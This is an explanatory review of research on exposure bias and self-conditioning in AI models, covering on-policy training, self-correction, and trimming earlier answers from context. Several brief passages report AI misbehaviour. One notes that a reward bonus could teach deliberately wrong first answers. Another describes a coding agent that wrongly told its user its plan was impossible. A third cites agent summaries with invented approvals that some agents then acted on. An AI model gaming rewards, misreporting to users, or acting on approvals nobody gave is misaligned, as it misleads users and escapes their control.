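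Running a video generator inside its own training loop would normally take too much memory. The model builds each frame by removing noise in several steps, and exact training would have to trace the effect of every weight back through all the steps of all the frames. Huang and colleagues use a model that needs only a few steps, and they compute updates through just one step per frame, without tracing effects back into earlier frames. So the model learns to make a good frame from a flawed history, but training doesn't directly reward it for making early frames that are easy to continue.

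CausVid, an earlier system, used one of the same losses but generated its training clips from noisy recorded frames. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss therefore improved clips that the model would never produce in use.

Self Forcing generates 17 frames a second on a single graphics processor, with a delay of under a second, and its quality matches or exceeds that of much slower generators. The speed comes mostly from the few-step design, so it is weak evidence about exposure bias. The quality is better evidence, because Huang and colleagues found that Self Forcing also outperformed training on recorded frames given the same training time.

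Drift still occurs, however. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shift and blurring can persist even after the mismatch is removed, so exposure bias isn't their only cause. The mismatch could also return in longer videos, because a model trained on its own ten-second clips hasn't been trained on what its output looks like after two minutes.

### Learning from a reward

A reward is a score for a finished sequence. It requires no expert who can continue from a bad history, only a way to judge the result. Ranzato and colleagues used the REINFORCE algorithm, which samples a sequence $\hat{y}$, scores it, and changes the model in the direction

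$$\big(r(\hat{y}) - b\big)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a typical reward for comparison. If a sequence scores above $b$, training makes every word in it more probable given the words before it, and if it scores below $b$, less probable. If a sequence contains a mistake but still scores above $b$, training also reinforces the words that led to the recovery.

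The method fails if it starts from an untrained model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and random sampling would practically never find a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a model trained in the ordinary way and gradually replaced the recorded words with the model's own. In summarisation, translation and captioning, the resulting models did better with greedy decoding than ordinary models did with beam search. Greedy decoding was also at least ten times faster than beam search with ten candidates.

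However, these models were also trained directly on the metric used to evaluate them. That would improve their scores even without exposure bias, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from conditioning on their own outputs.

### Why recorded corrections taught less

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to teach language models to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a maths problem, then asked it to look for a possible error and rewrite its solution. The model received no feedback on whether its first attempt was right. The table gives results on 500 problems, and the last two columns are shares of all 500.

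| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Recorded successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

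One of two problems with supervised training on recorded corrections was a mismatch between the recorded first attempts and the model's own. The recorded attempts came from the model before this training, and training changes the mistakes a model makes. As training continued, the model got better at correcting the recorded attempts but worse at correcting its own.

The programming results show most clearly that a model can repair programs it is given and still fail to improve its own. A model trained on paired solutions repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

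In the other failure, models learned to leave their answers unchanged. In the fourth row of the table, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Training on the model's own attempts doesn't prevent this. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the gain from the first to the second. A model can earn full reward on the training problems without learning to correct mistakes, by getting the first attempt right and repeating it.

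SCoRe counters this in two stages. It first rewards only the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that many mistakes remain to correct. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2.

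Such a bonus could in principle teach a model to give wrong first answers. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus.

In maths, SCoRe's gain came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Compared with the untrained model, the change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 percentage points, and this reduction accounted for 14.4 of them. The share of problems fixed rose by only 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers left to fix. In programming, the share of problems fixed nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

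Even so, the trained model could make good use of its earlier attempt. With 32 solutions allowed per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for corrections raised it by 10.5. GPT-OSS-20B, as described earlier, got worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, so whether a model benefits from conditioning on its earlier work seems to depend on its training.

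Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, while an agent's run has hundreds of steps. Today's reasoning models have had much more reinforcement learning on long solutions. This is one of the two possible reasons given earlier for why the Qwen3 reasoning models didn't self-condition.

### When the answer stays the same

On-policy training is simplest when the right answer doesn't depend on what the model has already written. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, has one solution whatever the solver has filled in so far. In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) trained a network that fills in the whole grid at once, then rereads and revises its guess over many rounds.

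In ordinary training, the previous guess came from a single pass over a noisy version of the correct solution, whereas in use it came from many rounds of the network's own revisions. The network solved about a third of a set of very hard puzzles and then stopped improving. Further rounds made it more confident in wrong grids.

Helbling and colleagues then produced the training guesses by running the network's own revision process, and kept the rest of the training objective the same. The share of puzzles solved rose from 32.6% to 99.2%, averaged over three training runs. On logic puzzles it rose from 36.9% to 99.9%, although results from ordinary training varied widely between runs.

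This effect is far larger than any in the text experiments. The network can change every square in every round, so it can still correct earlier mistakes, and the target is always right. Difficulty matters too, because the ordinary method already solved 99% of an easier set of Sudokus.

Image generators, which turn noise into a picture step by step, can be trained in a similar way. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model take one step of its own from a noisy version of a real picture, then trains it to reach the original picture from the result of that step. Suppose a pixel's true value is 0, and halfway through the process its value should be 0.5. If the model's own step leaves it at 0.6, training with the usual target would teach the model to subtract 0.5, which leaves the pixel at 0.1, while the corrected target teaches it to subtract 0.6 and reach 0.

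SOAR scored 0.78 on a test of whether pictures contain what the user asked for, compared with 0.70 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods used 10,000 updates, but SOAR trained on extra states in each update, so more computation may explain part of the gain. A single step also can't expose the model to errors that build on one another.

### Visited histories and artificial ones

There would be little reason to run the model during training if artificial errors worked just as well. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared artificial errors with the model's own in a search system for questions that need several passages. For example, to find who voices the title character of the animated series featuring Kuvira, the system needs a passage about Kuvira, then one about the series, then one about its title character. It adds each passage it finds to its next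 query, so a wrong passage stays in the query for the rest of the search.

The correct passages for each question are known, so the target for any history is the earliest correct passage still missing from it. Qiu and colleagues could therefore change the histories without changing how they chose targets. Half of the training histories were always correct. The table shows what they used for the other half, and how often the system found every passage a question needed within its first five results.

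| Other half of the training histories | All passages found |
| --- | --- |
| Correct passages only | 44.6% |
| Artificial errors, made once | 47.9% |
| Artificial errors, new in every round | 47.1% |
| Visited by an earlier system, collected once | 48.4% |
| Visited by an earlier system, new sample in every round | 47.0% |
| Visited by the current system, collected in every round | 50.5% |

The artificial errors were plausible but wrong passages inserted into correct histories, with the overall number of wrong passages matched to that in the visited histories. These errors gave more than half of the total gain. Real mistakes from an earlier system were hardly better. Only mistakes from the current system were clearly better, which supports the idea that a fixed set of errors goes out of date.

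Each row comes from a single training run, though, and the last row's score may be high by chance. Five more runs of the same method averaged 49.3%, less than a point above the system with histories collected once. The evidence for fresh histories is stronger on questions that need longer chains of passages than any in training. On one such set, the system with fresh histories found all the passages within ten results for 28.0% of questions, compared with 22.7% for the system with histories collected once. The five extra runs averaged 29.6% on that set.

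Qiu and colleagues also gave three of the systems the same histories, all from the system trained on correct passages, and checked how often each found a missing passage in the next step.

| Wrong passages in the history | Trained on correct histories | Visited, collected once | Visited, collected in every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
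| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in recovery from errors. The test is a little unfair to the system trained on correct histories, because its own failures determined which histories contain errors. But when the histories came from the system trained with fresh ones, the pattern was the same and the gaps were smaller. With one wrong passage, the system trained with fresh histories succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the system trained on correct histories. With two or more wrong passages, the success rates were 24.2% and 20.0%.

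Deleting the wrong passages from the histories raised success from 20.8% to 32.1% for the system trained on correct histories, but only from 33.1% to 35.3% for the system trained on its own fresh histories. Training on its own fresh histories had therefore removed most of the harm done by wrong passages in the query. Even after the deletion, both systems did much worse than on histories that had been clean from the start, because the questions that lead to mistakes are also harder.

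### What on-policy training costs

The model has to generate its training data one element at a time. In the arithmetic experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, this made training take about 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation as using fixed text. Dhakal and colleagues call this inefficiency the main drawback of on-policy distillation. Qiu and colleagues' search system took 60 minutes to train instead of 37, and 32 of the 60 minutes were spent running the system. It also needed an ordinary system that was already trained to supply its first histories.

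Developers can reduce how much text a model has to generate for training by using its own outputs for only part of the training data. Agarwal and colleagues found that arithmetic performance typically kept improving as the share of the model's own outputs rose above 25%, but Qiu and colleagues found that an equal mixture of the model's outputs and other text worked slightly better than its outputs alone.

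Finding an expert that gives good advice after a mistake is harder. A language model used as a teacher was also trained mostly on correct text. If the student writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the teacher may give a high probability to a sentence about Sydney's federal parliament, and the student then learns to write text consistent with its error. On-policy distillation can't be expected to teach the student to recover from mistakes better than the teacher can. Human experts have a related difficulty when they label recordings of a car they aren't driving with the correct steering, because they can't feel how the car responds.

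Rewarding the final result removes the need for feedback at each step, but it gives the model much less information. For a 500-token answer, a teacher provides a full set of probabilities for each token, while a reward is a single number. Qin and colleagues argue that such rewards make it hard to tell which step caused a failure, and that a model can learn to exploit flaws in the score. These rewards also reinforce wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

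Early in training, a model's own outputs may give it almost nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts, all eight fail more than 99% of the time and receive the same reward. A teacher's probabilities are also of little use when the preceding text is gibberish. This is why Agarwal and colleagues, like Ranzato and colleagues before them, started from models already trained on correct histories.

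Late in training, a model can make too few mistakes to keep learning how to recover from them. If it errs once in 10,000 steps, 99% of its 100-step runs contain no mistake, and it learns nothing about recovery from those runs. Starting some runs from saved mistakes can help. Kumar and colleagues sometimes gave the model first attempts written by the original model and trained it on its own corrections of them. They found that this could help substantially, especially when training data were limited.

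## Does removing a model's earlier answers at run time help?

History dropout hides part of the history during training. A developer can instead delete some of the model's earlier answers from the context at run time. This needs no training, works with models the developer can't modify, and shortens the context. A deleted error can no longer mislead the model, but useful work may be deleted with it.

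### Real conversations with fewer answers

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real chatbot conversations of five to ten exchanges. GPT-5.2 and three open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters wrote new replies from the second exchange onwards, once with the full conversation and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reply from a reduced version with the one from the full conversation, and judged which was better and which stayed more on topic.

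The table shows the number of models, out of four, for which each reduced version was comparable to the full conversation. The standard was generous because a version still counted as comparable if it was worse by a small but statistically significant margin.

| What the model sees besides the new message | Comparable quality | Comparable on topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All user messages, with each answer cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
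| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with no answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Replacing the model's earlier answers with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping them in full, and it made the median reply about 25% shorter. In one conversation about an algorithm for training neural networks, a user asked a follow-up question about a special case. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters that mostly answered the previous question again, whereas with summaries it addressed the new question in 3,754 characters.

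Deleting answers often does little harm because many user messages don't depend on them. About 36% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 31% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33% referred back without such feedback ("Reflect on your response"), and some of those can't be answered without the earlier reply.

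In the main test, the earlier answers came from the recorded conversations, so most of the answers presented to a model as its own were written by other models. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own answers instead, two of the open models did better with none of their earlier answers than with all of them. Those answers were probably worse than the recorded ones, which came from leading commercial chatbots, so removing them did less harm. GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with its earlier answers included.

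These results depend on GPT-5's judgment. One of the researchers checked 80 of its comparisons and agreed with its verdict on quality in 74, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. A length limit may also have favoured the short histories, because a model that rambles in response to its history is more likely to run out of space. The smallest model could write only 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning, and GPT-5 criticised some of its replies for stopping mid-sentence.

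A test on 103 school maths problems didn't need a judge, because each problem had a known answer. The user revealed each problem piece by piece, as in Laban and Hayashi's study of multi-turn conversations. Removing the model's earlier replies partly restored accuracy. The user's messages stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the replies cause some of the drop in accuracy in such conversations, although removing them also shortened the context.

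Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier answers. If $\hat{P}$ is the estimated probability that the full history would give the better reply, $l$ the length of the earlier answers and $\bar{l}$ their average length, the system keeps the answers when

$$\hat{P} - \lambda\,\frac{l}{\bar{l}} \ge \tau.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, for example, a 45% chance is enough to keep a history of average length but not one twice as long. The system performed over 99% as well as with the full history while using 87% of the tokens. The saving was modest and the classifier's predictions were weak, so it seems hard to tell in advance when a model will need its earlier answers.

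### How often do earlier answers contaminate later ones?

In one conversation, a user asked for code that plots data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer in the context, it wrote correct code.

Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 of the conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), with at least one in 39% of the conversations. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was that GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier answer's content or style despite a new instruction. It wrongly reused code in 30 cases and repeated false facts in 27.

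They then checked whether a long context alone could cause these problems. For the 96 flagged replies in those three categories, they replaced every earlier answer with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or, for the code cases, from random Python programs. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies, and the judge flagged none of them.

Huang and colleagues retested only the flagged replies, so some flags would have disappeared by chance, as with the resets in LongDS-Bench. Generating new replies from the original histories would have shown how many. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because even if every reply had the same 14.3% chance of a flag, about 14 of the 96 new replies should have been flagged.

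A more serious problem is that the judge checked for material carried over from earlier answers. A random passage about a Norwegian lake contains nothing that could plausibly turn up in a reply about t-SNE, so a result close to zero was almost guaranteed. The test makes it unlikely that length alone produced the flags, but it didn't measure whether the new replies were any good. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

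The 14.3% figure also doesn't measure the net harm from keeping old answers, because a reply can wrongly reuse one setting from an earlier program while correctly reusing the other forty lines.

### Judging new evidence without the history

Speech offers a cleaner test because researchers can change a model's previous answer while keeping the new evidence the same. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that listen to speech in short chunks and name the speaker's emotion after each one. Such systems often include the previous label in the next prompt.

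Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model that processes speech directly, on 120 chunks of acted speech, 20 for each of six emotions. The model labelled each chunk without a previous label and then with each of the six possible labels in turn. Its accuracy was 72.50% without a label and averaged 30.42% with one. A model that always copied the label it was given would have scored 16.7%, since one label in six was correct. When the previous label was wrong, Qwen2-Audio adopted it 71% of the time, ranging from 5% for "happy" to 98% for "fearful".

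Telling the model to ignore the previous label didn't stop it from adopting wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tried ten prompts, seven of which forbade using the previous label. With every prompt, the model adopted at least 59.7% of the wrong labels, and the three most emphatic prompts did worst.

Qwen2-Audio is an extreme case, though. In a smaller test on recorded conversations, Qwen2.5-Omni lost only 2 to 4.5 percentage points when it saw a previous label, and Phi-4-multimodal gained 29 to 39. Only one in seven of those labels was correct, which could explain at most about 8 points of Phi-4-multimodal's gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the label text stabilized a model that did badly with the plain prompt.

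Their remedy, EmoUpdate, has the model judge the audio with no history in its prompt, and brings in the history afterwards by a Bayesian update. Let $q_t(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to emotion $y$ from the current audio alone, and $p_{t-1}(y)$ the system's belief after the previous chunk. With $K$ emotions and a probability $\rho$ that the emotion stays the same, the system first computes what to expect before listening:

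$$\bar{p}_t(y) = \rho\,p_{t-1}(y) + \frac{1-\rho}{K-1}\left[1 - p_{t-1}(y)\right].$$

It then multiplies this expectation by the evidence from the audio and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_t(y) = \frac{q_t(y)\,\bar{p}_t(y)}{\sum_{y'} q_t(y')\,\bar{p}_t(y')}.$$

Suppose there are six emotions, $\rho = 0.8$, and the system is 80% sure that the speaker was sad. The next chunk sounds angry.

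| Emotion | Previous belief | Expected before listening | From the audio alone | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sad | 80% | 64.8% | 20% | 69.7% |
| Angry | 4% | 7.0% | 60% | 22.7% |
| Each of the other four | 4% | 7.0% | 5% | 1.9% |

The product is 0.648 × 0.20 = 0.130 for sad and 0.0704 × 0.60 = 0.042 for angry. The six products sum to 0.186, so the new belief in sad is 0.130/0.186, or about 70%, and the system keeps its label. If the next chunk gives the same evidence, angry overtakes sad by 51% to 45%. A single chunk that sounded 90% angry and 6% sad would have changed the label immediately.

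The history still affects the conclusion, but it no longer affects how the model processes the audio. But the update assumes that each chunk supplies new evidence. If the model always misclassifies a speaker's naturally tense voice as angry, each additional chunk will make the system more confident in the same mistake.

Removing the history altogether would also remove correct labels, which can improve accuracy. On ambiguous chunks, where the model was relatively unsure from the audio alone, a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 points across three models and two datasets. But a previous label counted as correct if it matched the current emotion, so a model could get this gain just by copying it.

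Whether the label is worth including depends on how often it is still right. On ambiguous chunks of the acted speech, Qwen2-Audio was right 64% of the time without a label and 100% of the time with a correct one. It adopted wrong labels 87% of the time, which leaves an accuracy of roughly 13% at best. If the label is right with probability $s$, including it helps only if

$$100s + 13(1-s) > 64,$$

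or when $s$ is above about 59%. In these recordings the emotion stays the same from one chunk to the next 83% of the time. If the model's previous answer was right 70% of the time, its label would still be right about 0.83 × 0.70 = 58% of the time, which is just short of the threshold. In a continuous run, mistakes also feed into later mistakes. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy over whole recordings was 20.7% when it saw its own previous label and 69.6% when it judged each chunk separately.

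The Bayesian update kept some of the benefit of history without this damage. Starting from the same judgments of the audio, it raised accuracy on ambiguous chunks by 0.6 to 24 points, although three of the six gains were small enough to be due to chance. On easy chunks it gained at most 1.3 points. The largest gain came from conversations in which the emotion usually changed between chunks. There the update used a table, learned from separate recordings, of which emotions tend to follow which, so the earlier label helped predict the change.

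For developers who can't control the prompt, Liu and colleagues measured how much each previous label shifts the model's probabilities on average, then reversed that shift in new outputs. This raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 30.42% to 53.89%, still well short of the 72.50% it reached without the previous label.

### Keeping only the latest turns

Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler kind of removal in the running-sum task, where a model adds one number per turn to a total. They kept only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B, which answered without reasoning first, stayed accurate for longer as they shortened this window. The task suits the method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from its past answers.

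They see this as a way to limit a model's exposure to its own errors, but a shorter window doesn't necessarily lower the *share* of visible turns that are wrong. In the rough model given earlier, only that share matters, and the error rate settles at the same level whether the window holds five turns or five hundred. So either the number of visible errors also matters, or the model simply works better with a shorter context. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by deleting only wrong turns in one run and the same number of correct turns in another.

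A short window also makes an existing error permanent. If the latest total is 10 too high, the model can't recompute it once the earlier words are gone. Sinha and colleagues also tried rechecking, which keeps the evidence needed for a correction but did not reliably help.

### Clearing the context of coding agents

Coding agents run for so long that developers often have to remove part of the context. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs, such as files and test logs, made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so most of the context isn't the agent's own writing.

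The study compared three ways of handling an agent's history on 500 real software problems. The first kept the full history. The second replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept everything the agent had written. The third had a language model summarise old turns, including the agent's own reasoning. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | Complete history | Old tool outputs hidden | Old turns summarised |
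| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

In most cases, both kinds of removal cut the cost roughly in half. Only the two drops in the last row were statistically significant. Lindenbauer and colleagues have good evidence that agents rarely need old tool outputs in full. Their evidence about self-conditioning is much weaker, because hiding tool outputs leaves all of the agent's own mistakes in place. Summaries had no clear advantage, although they should have had one if those mistakes were a major cause of failure.

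Tool outputs can also be harmful because they go out of date. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested agents that fill in expense forms and found that they did better with only their last five tool calls than with the full history. The paper attributes this to older outputs showing earlier states of the form, which an agent can mistake for the current one. A source file that an agent read an hour ago, however, may be unchanged and still needed. *SWE-Master* (2026) argues that agents that lose such files must reread them or may invent their contents.

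Rereading removed material can cancel out the savings from removing it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) cites a measurement by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38% of tool-output tokens coincided with a 6.8% higher cost. Caching may also contribute. Providers often charge much less for text that is identical to the start of the previous request, but after a deletion near the start, the model has to process everything that follows again at full price. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and a developer cuts a context from 100,000 tokens to 62,000 by deleting text near the start. The next request then costs about six times as much as it would have without the cut, and the agent needs about 14 further steps to recover the extra cost.

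The content kept in a shortened history seems to matter more than its length. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly try to improve on their best solution so far. After the first tenth of a run, 12.0% of attempts set a new best when the agent saw a short digest of each earlier attempt and its result, compared with 10.2% with the standard context and 9.7% with ordinary summarising. These differences are small, but the digests covered 42 earlier attempts on average in about a third less text than the standard context, so the agent could see what had already failed.

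The agent's own reasoning is harder to replace than a file, because the agent can't look it up anywhere else. Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-AGILE* that keeping all past reasoning overloads the context, while deleting it makes the agent work everything out again at every step. Their system keeps recent reasoning in full and reduces older reasoning to short digests.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a case in which losing earlier context changed the outcome. A coding agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted, but before the agent built anything, the surrounding software replaced its history with a summary. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its earlier plan was impossible.

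Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the summary. With the complete history, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They then tested three ways of shortening the history, with 35 runs each. Their own method keeps every user message and everything the agent said outside its private reasoning, and tells the agent what kinds of content are missing. Agents kept to the plan about twice as often with this method as with the other two, the standard summary and a popular alternative. The test covered only one session, and the researchers were evaluating their own method, but it is a clear example of an agent's earlier output helping it keep to a good decision.

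### When is removal safe?

Let $x$ be everything that stays in the context, $h$ the earlier answers that might be removed, and $y$ the correct next output. With the answers in place, the model's average log loss is $H(y \mid x, h) + D_{\text{with}}$. The first term is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, and the second is the loss from the model's imperfect use of what it reads. Without the answers, the loss is $H(y \mid x) + D_{\text{without}}$. Removal therefore helps when

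$$D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}} > H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, h) = I(y; h \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the earlier answers add, which also determined the downside of history dropout. The left-hand side is the extra loss from misusing them. Suppose the information in the answers could lower the loss by 0.10, but the model's imperfect predictions add 0.30 to the loss with the answers and 0.10 without them. Removing the answers then lowers the total loss by 0.10. If a better model's imperfect predictions add only 0.12 with the answers and still 0.10 without them, removing the answers raises its total loss by 0.08. This would explain why deleting answers could help weaker models in Huang and colleagues' conversations but make GPT-5.2's replies worse.

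A perfect predictor loses nothing from the removal if $I(y; h \mid x) = 0$. This is true if the current input is enough by itself, as with a new, unrelated question or a chunk of speech in which the emotion is obvious. It is also true if the context stores everything in the old answers that still matters, such as the latest total in the running sum.

The stored record has to be right, though, because the text that would reveal a mistake in it may be gone. Repeated summarising is risky for this reason, since each new summary is usually based on the previous one and the model is again conditioning on its own output. If a summary contains ten facts and each independently has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite intact, there is a 90% chance that all ten survive one rewrite but only a 61% chance that they survive five. Woolford and Suzuki cite a study in which agents' summaries of their own work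 contained approvals that nobody had given, and some agents then acted on them.

A developer can reduce this risk by checking the record against something other than the model's memory. A program can compute the total, a test can confirm that the code still works, and the user's original message can show what they approved. Serval's reminders in the ledger task worked this way, giving the model the true count instead of its own.

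An agent can't check or recover some information later, such as the contents of a web page that has since changed or the reason it rejected a plan. *When the harness decides success* (2026) discusses this problem and reports one AI provider's explanation for its model's better results on a set of puzzle games. The provider credited keeping the model's earlier reasoning and summarising old turns instead of cutting them off, but it published only the combined effect of the two changes.

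Removal is less risky if it is reversible. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent set a tool output aside and later restore its exact contents. Restoration helps only if the agent can detect that something is missing. If the context contains no record of a payment the agent has made, the agent has no reason to search the archive before paying again, so a short note of the payment should stay in the context even if the details are removed.
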